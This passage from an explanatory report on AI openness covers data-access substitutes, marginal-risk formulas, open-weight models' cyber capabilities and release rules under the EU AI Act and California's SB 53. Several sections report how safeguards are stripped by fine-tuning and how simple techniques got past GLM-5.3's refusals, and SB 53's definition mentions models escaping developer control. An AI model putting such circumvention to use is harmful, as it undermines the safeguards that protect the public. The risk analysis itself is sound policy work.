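A developer who can't publish the data can offer a description (what the OSI calls data information), a sample, synthetic data or gated access. Synthetic data is made up of records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Gated access lets approved people use the real data under set conditions. In the table, an auditor checks the speech model and an adapter changes it for another dialect.

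| Substitute | What an auditor can do | What an adapter can do | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data information** | Look for gaps in the description, but not confirm that it is true | Collect similar recordings | Low, unless it identifies a very small group |
| **Sample** | Find common faults, but easily miss rare ones | Learn the format and train a little | The same as full release for the children included |
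| **Synthetic data** | Test the code, but not find faults in the original recordings | Practise training, and perhaps improve the model | Artificial records may resemble real children too closely |
| **Gated access** | Search all the recordings, if the rules permit it | Train on them, if the rules allow the new weights out | Leaks and misuse by people with access |

A good description should be specific enough to show what is missing. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* describes a blueprint that Open Future and Mozilla drew up for a proposed EU summary of training data. Its questions cover the dataset in general, the individual sources, the diversity of the data and how the developer processed it. The university could report hours of speech by age and dialect, the type of microphone and the wording of the consent form, but everyone else would still have to trust that the report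 was accurate.

Random samples can miss rare cases, as with the tagged cassava photographs. If ten of the 2,000 children stammer, a random sample of 50 would probably include none of them. A deliberately chosen sample could include them, but it would expose the children who are easiest to recognise.

Synthetic data has the same difficulty. A program that learns only the general pattern of the recordings may not generate realistic stammering. If it learns the ten children closely enough to imitate them, it may nearly copy their recordings. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso measured this trade-off in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), using tables of personal records instead of speech. They found that synthetic data either failed to prevent attackers from inferring private information or lost much of its usefulness. It balanced privacy and usefulness no better than older methods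 of anonymisation, and the balance was harder to predict. So a developer shouldn't assume that data is safe to publish just because it is synthetic.

Withholding the data doesn't remove the risk entirely either, whichever of the four substitutes the university uses, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had occurred in only one training document. A speech-to-text model produces text, so it seems more likely to reveal something a child said than the sound of the child's voice, but the university should test for this before it publishes the weights.

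The legal test for anonymous data may also change. According to Dastra (2026), which follows data protection news, the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on anonymisation and on web scraping for generative AI on 8 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. A developer who relies on disguised or synthetic recordings in Europe should check the final text.

Gated access works best combined with some of the other substitutes. The university could publish a detailed description, let applicants write and test their programs on synthetic recordings, and then run the programs on the real ones. Somebody would still have to manage access and pay for it.

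### The proposed stewardship pathway

The children's recordings are the kind of data for which Stinckwich and colleagues proposed governed access through a data trust or similar institution. In this case, the study's conditions might look like this:

- **Lawful basis:** parents consent to training and audits, but not to publication.
- **Representation:** parents from both the capital and the countryside help to run the trust.
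- **Access conditions:** approved people work on the trust's computers and can't download recordings.
- **Benefit-sharing:** the schools that took part get help in using the model.
- **Review procedures:** someone outside the trust regularly checks its decisions.
- **Responsibility:** a named institution is answerable for leaks, and for "mission creep" such as using the recordings to identify speakers.

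The university could then train on recordings of all 2,000 children, and an auditor could search every recording. This would address most of the DPGA's concern about accountability. Users would still partly depend on the trust, which could turn away a ministry that wanted to retrain the model, or run out of money and close. To address these risks, the pathway would need a deadline for decisions, a way to appeal them and a successor to take over the data. The study leaves such details open, and one of the questions it lists as unresolved is how stewardship should work when full openness is impossible or undesirable.

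In their reply, Gimpel and Mirón Torres explain that the DPGA's existing rules cover little of this. The Standard requires owners to state who owns the data and what rights others have to reuse or distribute it. The DPGA's Maturity Framework goes into more detail on how a project governs itself and accepts contributions, but it doesn't cover gated or closed data.

It is reasonable to want better tools for governing data before relaxing the requirement for open data, but they didn't specify which tools would be good enough. In 2024, Nordhaug listed the unsolved problems as data governance, consent and licensing, and compliance with regulations. Without a test for whether these problems are solved, the DPGA could postpone an exception indefinitely. A trial with a few health and language datasets would produce better evidence than further discussion, because it would show how often trusts refuse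 access, what they cost and whether outsiders find faults.

The two sides may be closer than their public positions suggest. Tarkowski recommends publishing more open data and using data commons, shared resources with rules set by a community, for data that can't be open. Mirón Torres was one of the experts who helped design Tarkowski's paper. This doesn't commit the DPGA to the paper's conclusions, but it shows that the secretariat has been considering alternatives since at least October 2024, when the workshop behind the paper took place.

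### The review in the second half of 2026

By June 2026, when the DPGA was reviewing the open data clause, it had some experience applying the clause to AI systems. Stinckwich and colleagues report that in late 2025 a few AI applications were under tentative review, pending answers to questions about training data and evidence on harm.

Gimpel's July post on AI crawlers gave little sign of a reversal. Gimpel described the goal as strengthening the practice of openness, "not a retreat" from it. But the post mainly concerned datasets and content that are already DPGs, so it is only indirect evidence about the rule for AI systems.

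The DPGA's members met in Paris from 17 to 19 November 2026, with the French government as co-host. Each member organisation could appoint two people to the invitation-only meeting, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *2026 DPGA Annual Members Meeting*. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), published a week earlier, announced a session on putting the OSI's definition into practice, with the OSI, Creative Commons and the DPGA's standards team. The agenda included licensing, data privacy, compliance, verification and whether it helps to distinguish open weights from open-source AI. Another session would consider how the Standard could encourage AI systems to credit their sources. These topics overlap with the review, but the announcement didn't mention a vote or a proposal to change the data rule.

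The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) announced no decision on training data in its news from the meeting, so the requirement from May 2025 still applies. A developer with private data therefore has little reason to apply in the hope of an exception. According to Gimpel's 2024 account of the procedure, far-reaching changes to the Standard go through four weeks of public comment on GitHub, so developers should get some warning if the DPGA decides to accept governed access.

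## Estimating the harm that releasing a component could add

The DPGA requires AI developers to describe how people could misuse their systems, but gives them no method for estimating the harm. Some of that harm would happen even if the developer released nothing, so the estimate should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it.

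Estimating the added harm takes a few minutes for the cassava classifier. An insurer could run the published weights on photographs of a farm and refuse to cover it, but the insurer could already send an agronomist to look at the plants. The estimate is much harder for a general-purpose language model, which has thousands of possible uses.

### What each component gives a misuser

The weights are usually the most useful component for someone with bad intentions because they contain the result of expensive training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices. A criminal with only the training code would have to pay for the training again and find the data, but could avoid both by downloading the weights.

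| Component | What it adds to a misuser's ability |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | A working model to run in private and adapt |
| Training code | Cheaper adaptation if the weights are available; otherwise a recipe that still needs data and computing power |
| Inference code | Some saved programming, often very little because free substitutes exist |
| Documentation | Knowledge of what the model does well and where it fails |
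| Data | Depends on the contents, such as personal records |

The components affect each other, so a developer can't estimate the risk of each one separately and add up the results. If h(S) is the expected harm after the release of a set of components S, then component i adds

h(S together with i) − h(S)

Releasing training code adds little harm while the weights are secret, but it may add more once they are public. A developer who plans to publish both should therefore assess them together.

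Releasing documentation seldom adds much harm, except when the model is used to protect something. Suppose a bank publishes a fraud-detection model and discloses in the model card that it misses most fraudulent transfers below $50. Thieves could read the card and keep their transfers below that amount. They could also discover the weakness by testing the weights on their own computers, so withholding the card would only slow them down.

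A developer that releases the weights also loses most ways to limit the damage later. It can delete the files from its own website but can't recall other people's copies, and those people can pass them on. It can't see what people do with the model on private computers, although Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host open models for others may be able to help with monitoring. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

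A developer can postpone releasing a model's weights but can't undo the release. The estimate therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that safety depends largely on the system around a model and where people use it. For example, a model asked to write a message from a bank can't detect whether the bank or a thief will send it. Testing the model alone can show that it writes convincing messages, but to estimate the harm from releasing the weights, a developer also needs to know about thieves, banks and spam filters.

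### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps, which an analyst has to repeat for each kind of misuse:

1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, explains how it would happen, and describes who would do it and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government's hackers need separate analyses, and so do finding flaws in software and writing malware, which people often combine as "cyber risk".
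2. **Existing risk.** The analyst establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models. Fraudsters sent fake emails long before they had language models.
3. **Existing defences.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst looks for evidence that open models make the harm more common or more serious, given those defences. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, it adds little. A filter that stops human-written fraud may also stop the machine-written kind.
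5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defences can improve after a release, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The authors tried the framework on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for one of them, automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used search tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models.

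They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. But open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, which made the abuse easier for people without technical skill, and victims had already been documented. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so restricting them was no longer feasible. They thought it more practical to act against models made for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

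They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. The incomplete analyses also don't show that the risk is low. If nobody has measured how many frauds happen without a model, the marginal risk is unknown, and a developer shouldn't enter it as zero.

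The framework covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse. It therefore leaves out well-intentioned mistakes, such as the agricultural agency using the leaf classifier on the wrong variety. It also has no way to weigh harm against the benefits of a release, which is part of the decision that follows the estimate.

### A formula for expected added harm

Kapoor and colleagues describe their steps in words, but an analyst can turn them into a simple formula. For one kind of misuse, let

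- N be the number of serious attempts in a year,
- p the share of attempts that produce a working attack,
- d the share of working attacks that defences stop, and
- L the average loss from an attack that gets through.

The expected harm in a year is N · p · (1 − d) · L. Writing 0 for the world without the release and 1 for the world with it, the expected added harm is

ΔH = L · [ N₁ · p₁ · (1 − d₁) − N₀ · p₀ · (1 − d₀) ]

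The analyst identifies the threat to determine whose attempts to count and what L measures. The analyst then estimates N₀ and p₀ from the existing risk, d₀ from the existing defences, N₁ and p₁ from the evidence on marginal risk, and d₁ from the ease of defence. To account for uncertainty, the analyst repeats the calculation with other plausible values.

Suppose a university wants to publish the weights of a language model for a language that has few speakers and that no existing model writes well. The model would help schools and clinics, but fraudsters could use it to write messages that appear to come from a bank. The numbers in this example are invented.

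Without the model, fraudsters attempt 100 campaigns a year. In 30% of them the messages are convincing, and spam filters and bank staff stop 80% of those. The other six campaigns succeed:

100 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 6

With the model, fraud becomes easier, so there are 150 attempts, and 60% are convincing. If the defences stay the same, 18 succeed:

150 × 0.60 × (1 − 0.80) = 18

At an average loss of $20,000, the twelve additional frauds cost $240,000 a year. But the banks can also use the model, for example to train a better filter. If that filter raises the share of campaigns they stop from 80% to 90%, only nine succeed and the added harm falls to $60,000. The university should report both figures, because the banks will need time to build the filter and might never do so.

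The estimate is also sensitive to p₁, which the university has to guess before the release. With the old defences, the added harm is $120,000 if p₁ is 0.4 and $360,000 if it is 0.8. Testing whether volunteers can tell the model's messages from real ones would narrow this range, but would not show how many people will take up fraud.

The formula works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a release raises the yearly probability of an event that kills 100,000 people. If the increase is one in 100,000, the release adds one expected death a year. If it is one in 1,000, the release adds 100, and nobody has enough past cases to tell which figure is right. For such events, the formula is useful mainly for identifying which number people disagree about.

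### How the baseline changes the answer

The university has so far compared the release with a world in which no suitable model exists. It could instead compare the release with offering the same model only through a website it monitors, or with a world in which somebody has already published a similar model. Every row of the table assumes the old defences, so 18 campaigns succeed after the release in each case.

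| What happens if the university doesn't publish the weights | Attempts | Convincing | Successful frauds | Harm added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable model exists | 100 | 30% | 6 | $240,000 a year |
| The university offers the model through a monitored website | 120 | 50% | 12 | $120,000 a year |
| Another developer's open-weight model is almost as good | 150 | 55% | 16.5 | $30,000 a year |

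The same release adds eight times as much harm in the first row as in the last. Two people who agree on every fact about the model could still disagree about publishing it because they assume different baselines.

The right baseline is what would happen if the university did not release the weights. If it would run the website anyway, the second row applies. If another developer is about to publish a similar model, the baseline changes over time. For example, if that model will appear in six months, publishing now adds harm at $240,000 a year for the first six months and $30,000 a year after that, or $135,000 in the first year. Most of this harm would have happened later anyway, although the banks would have had six more months to prepare.

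This is why much of the research on open models measures how far they are behind closed ones. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) extended the argument to closed models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Uren thought progress in open-weight models had made the debate over such restrictions pointless.

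### Small increments and imperfect closed models

Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a large cumulative harm. Suppose that after the university's release ten other developers in turn publish slightly better models, and each leads to 1.5 more successful frauds a year. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of only $30,000 a year, but together they add $300,000 a year, which is more than the university's original release did.

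In general, if Rₖ is the yearly harm after release number k, the increments add up to the whole change:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Even if every developer observes a small limit on added risk, total risk can grow as new releases continue. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's open-weight models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They warned that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump, and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

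A developer can report two figures: the harm a release would add to the present situation, and the total harm compared with the situation on a fixed date. The fixed date helps when two developers are about to publish, because each could otherwise cite the other's plans as proof that its own release makes no difference.

Another objection, which favours openness, is that withholding the weights doesn't eliminate the harm, because people misuse closed models too, and closed models can leak. Meta tried to restrict access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but people soon shared them without permission. Kapoor and colleagues add that users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it. Monitoring is also difficult when the same request can be innocent or criminal. For example, a security engineer and a thief may both ask a model to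 look for flaws in a program.

So a fair comparison gives the closed alternative a realistic failure rate, as the row for the monitored website does. That rate varies a lot. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent comparison would be better. A result from the non-profit SaferAI does point in the same direction. It found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

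### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers of open models had estimated misuse by counting how often the released version refused harmful requests. That count is a poor measure of what happens after someone removes the refusals. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could.

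Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They produced one version that almost never refused, and others with extra training in biology or cybersecurity. They kept all of these versions private. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

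The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below that level, and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused requests. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

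In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The researchers used 264 security puzzles for training and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where the improvement was within the margin of error. Without hints, both the model and o3 failed in every simulated network. Most of the model's failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code at home, but would probably attract attention on somebody else's network.

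OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released it. As in the university's case, the result depends on the baseline. Gpt-oss added almost no capability compared with o3, but a little in biology compared with other open models. OpenAI could monitor use of o3, which was available only through its service, so gpt-oss could pose more risk even where the two models scored the same.

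The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and probably overstated the marginal risk. But they also used fairly simple tools and small collections of training examples, so a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the real tasks. The study provides evidence about p in the formula, but it does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many attacks defences would stop.

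It is still a better template for a developer's own assessment than a count of refusals, though few digital public goods projects could afford to copy it. A small team that fine-tunes an existing open model could look up the results for that model and test only what its own training added. The team's conclusions would also go out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers put every model they had evaluated well below "High" in cybersecurity, but this changed within about a year.

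### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In mid-2026 it compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience. In the second, they had to plan and carry out whole attacks on simulated networks.

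Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", it got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Breaking into the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

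In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, used the group's own index of cybersecurity tests and found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months in general ability.

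| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks that models can complete | About 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

The three estimates for cybersecurity agree fairly well, considering how different their methods are. They don't show whether the gap widened between the summer and October, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. A single test can also mislead. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) mentions a test on which GLM-5.3 reportedly beat two leading American models, although it did worse than Western models on other tests of security and programming.

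All these figures measure the ability to attack, not actual attacks. The closest to a realistic case is an experiment on Firefox. Browser developers often publish a security fix in the source code before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix while users are still unprotected. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The experiment shows that this ability is now public and cheap, but not how often criminals use it. Browser developers could reduce the danger by delivering updates sooner.

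This weakens Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that the marginal risk was low. One of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Anyone who relies on their conclusion today has to check whether that assumption still holds.

### What the lag implies for later releases

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many recommended security practices, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

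AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
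| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with OpenAI's service. They would be a better guide to an open release of the same models, because people with the weights could remove the safeguards.

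OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with similar abilities would appear around May or June 2027. This date is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned in the summer that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April. By September, however, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 strong in the kind of abilities that had distinguished Mythos Preview five months earlier.

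A lag in months also doesn't measure harm. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model six months behind the closed models is much less dangerous than they are if they have just made a jump like that, but hardly less dangerous if they barely improved in those six months.

For a developer with a model to release, the consequences depend on how the model compares with those already open. If it is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, publishing it probably adds little to what attackers can do, because they already have GLM-5.3 and nobody can take it back. The developer would still have to consider whether its model is cheaper to run or works in languages that GLM-5.3 handles badly. This reasoning would not apply to the first open model at the level of GPT-6 Astra. Until its release, no attacker could have run such a model in private without stealing it, so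 the average lag would not make the release any safer.

Developers also can't assume that the lag in cybersecurity applies to other dangers. AISI explicitly limits its conclusions to cyber capabilities, so a developer worried about biology or sexual images needs evidence on those. The lag is irrelevant to a narrow model such as the leaf classifier, which can't write programs.

### How openness helps defenders

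In the university's example, the banks' use of the model cut the added harm from $240,000 to $60,000, so an estimate that leaves out defenders can be badly wrong. There is some evidence of such defensive use in cybersecurity. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old. The count comes from the developer, but Anthropic's researchers also accept that the model's abilities can help defenders.

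Open weights have particular advantages for this work. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and search its software for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. The open models it tested were also cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

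Defenders don't always need open weights, however. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview a few months before attackers had anything similar, and those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is the best argument against Uren's view that restrictions had become pointless. But this head start helped only the selected organisations and the users of the software they examined. A small ministry running its own registration system would have had to wait for an open model, which reached attackers at the same time.

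Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. After finding a flaw, the defender still has to write a fix and get it installed everywhere, and the Firefox experiment shows how an open model can exploit the delay. A developer should therefore raise d₁ in the formula only as far as defenders can act in time. A bank with a security department might update its filter in a week, but a rural clinic may run unpatched software for years.

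## Setting the level of risk at which openness gives way

The university estimates that publishing its language model's weights would add $240,000 of fraud a year with the old spam filters in place. Suppose schools and clinics would save $400,000 a year by using the model. If the university only compares these two sums, it should publish, because the net gain is $160,000 a year.

Weighing works badly for rare disasters, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough. The alternative is a limit, which rules out a release above a certain level of risk whatever the benefits. A complete limit needs a severity s, such as a number of deaths, and a probability ε. If P₁(s) is the yearly probability of an incident at least that severe after the release, and P₀(s) is the probability without it, the rule is to refuse when

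P₁(s) − P₀(s) > ε

Somebody also has to judge whether a particular model exceeds the limit. None of the existing rules for open models supplies all of this.

### What the DPG Standard leaves out

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's ninth indicator, "do no harm by design", mostly requires developers to describe the steps they take against harm. AI developers also include the five-part risk assessment that Mirón Torres set out.

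The Standard gives neither s nor ε. Reviewers can reject an application for missing evidence, but the Standard doesn't state a level of danger at which they should reject a complete one. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its chatbot can help people make a nerve agent, and that the only safeguard is refusals that anyone with the weights can remove. The reviewers would surely hesitate, and they might find that the chatbot breaks an applicable law. If it doesn't, they would have to rely on their own reading of "do no harm".

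The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) did not fill this gap in 2026. Its review concerned the open data clause, and the news it published up to 18 November includes no limit on harm (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2026). In an October post about a meeting of open-source organisations in Halifax, Canada, it said that the practical force of principles such as "do no harm" depends on how people turn them into requirements, norms and evidence. The DPGA has done this for evidence, but it has not decided what evidence should lead to a refusal.

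Stinckwich and colleagues propose an annex to the Standard with a few mandatory indicators of social and economic value, risk, long-term sustainability and the health of the community that maintains a system. These indicators would help a ministry compare two systems, but none has a failing score. They also recommend formal ways for users to contest "higher-impact systems" without defining higher impact.

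### The case for keeping some models closed

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument for a limit in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had brought large benefits in software and that most AI models were safe to open. But they expected that developers would soon build some models for which the risks of open release would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

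They argue, in part, that open models differ from open software on security. When volunteers find a flaw in an open program, the maintainers can usually fix it and send out an update. A dangerous ability in a model is harder to remove, and a criminal who already has the weights won't install the safer version. They wanted developers to assess the risks before deciding whether to release a model, and governments to oversee decisions about the most capable ones.

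The paper doesn't give values for s or ε, so two people who accept all of it could still disagree about a particular model. It does usefully place the burden of proof on the developer of a highly capable model, who has to show that opening it is safe enough and can't rely on the good record of open-source software.

### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for severity. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act sets no minimum number of victims for systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

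Developers of open-source models below the threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above the threshold, this exemption ends, and developers must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though theft hardly matters once the weights are public.

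Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as open source for this purpose only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, nor does one that excludes companies with very many users. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. The training data need not be public, so a model can be open source under the AI Act and still fail the DPG Standard.

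The Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and would not change the threshold of 10²⁵.

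Computing power is easy to measure before a release, but it makes errors in both directions. A common approximation for the computing power used to train a language model is six operations per active weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

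DeepSeek's V3 was trained with a third of the computation set as the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold. The presumption therefore covered the Llama model but not V3, even though V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

Exceeding the threshold doesn't prohibit release either. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but a recall of open weights would affect only the copies that the developer and cooperative websites control.

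The AI Act also has a limit based on use, which matters more for small systems. It generally exempts open-source AI systems, but not those in its high-risk category, such as a system that helps decide who receives public benefits. Training the cassava classifier might take 3 billion operations per photograph on each pass. For 100 passes over 18,000 photographs, that is 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about one two-billionth of the threshold for systemic risk. A benefits classifier that took the same amount of computation to train would still be high-risk.

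### California's count of deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

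California's SB 53 sets no number for ε and refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and makes no exception for open weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks, but they choose their own thresholds. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, but the law doesn't authorise officials to forbid a release. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

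SB 53 also sets a baseline by not counting information that people could already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open model, to show that information was already available. This avoids much of the problem of small increments, in which each developer excuses its release by citing the previous one.

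SB 53's definition misses harm that is spread over many incidents. One fraud in the university's example costs $20,000, which is 1/50,000 of the limit, and SB 53 would not add the frauds together even if there were a million of them. Sexual images of real people fall outside the definition for the same reason. SB 53 can also require paperwork for a large model with no dangerous abilities, but this mistake does little harm because the developer may still publish the model.

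### United States federal policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew. It did not set a level of risk at which the government should act.

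President Biden commissioned the NTIA report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The report also predates GLM-5.3 and its attacks on Firefox. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting a level of risk above which a developer may not publish a model's weights.

| Rule | What it measures | Who decides | What happens above the line |
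|---|---|---|---|
| DPG Standard | Whether the developer has described risks and mitigations | DPGA reviewers | No line |
| Seger and colleagues' proposal | Risks against benefits for highly capable models | Developers, with government oversight | The developer keeps the model closed, at least at first |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Computing power, or the Commission's own assessment | European Commission | The open-source exemption ends and safety duties apply |
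| EU AI Act, high risk | Intended use | Usually the developer, under the Act's categories | The duties for high-risk systems apply |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or damage in one incident | The developer, under its own framework | The developer follows its framework |

The binding rules in the table mostly determine how much work a developer has to do before publishing a model, and none of them automatically stops publication.

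### What people lose when a developer withholds a model

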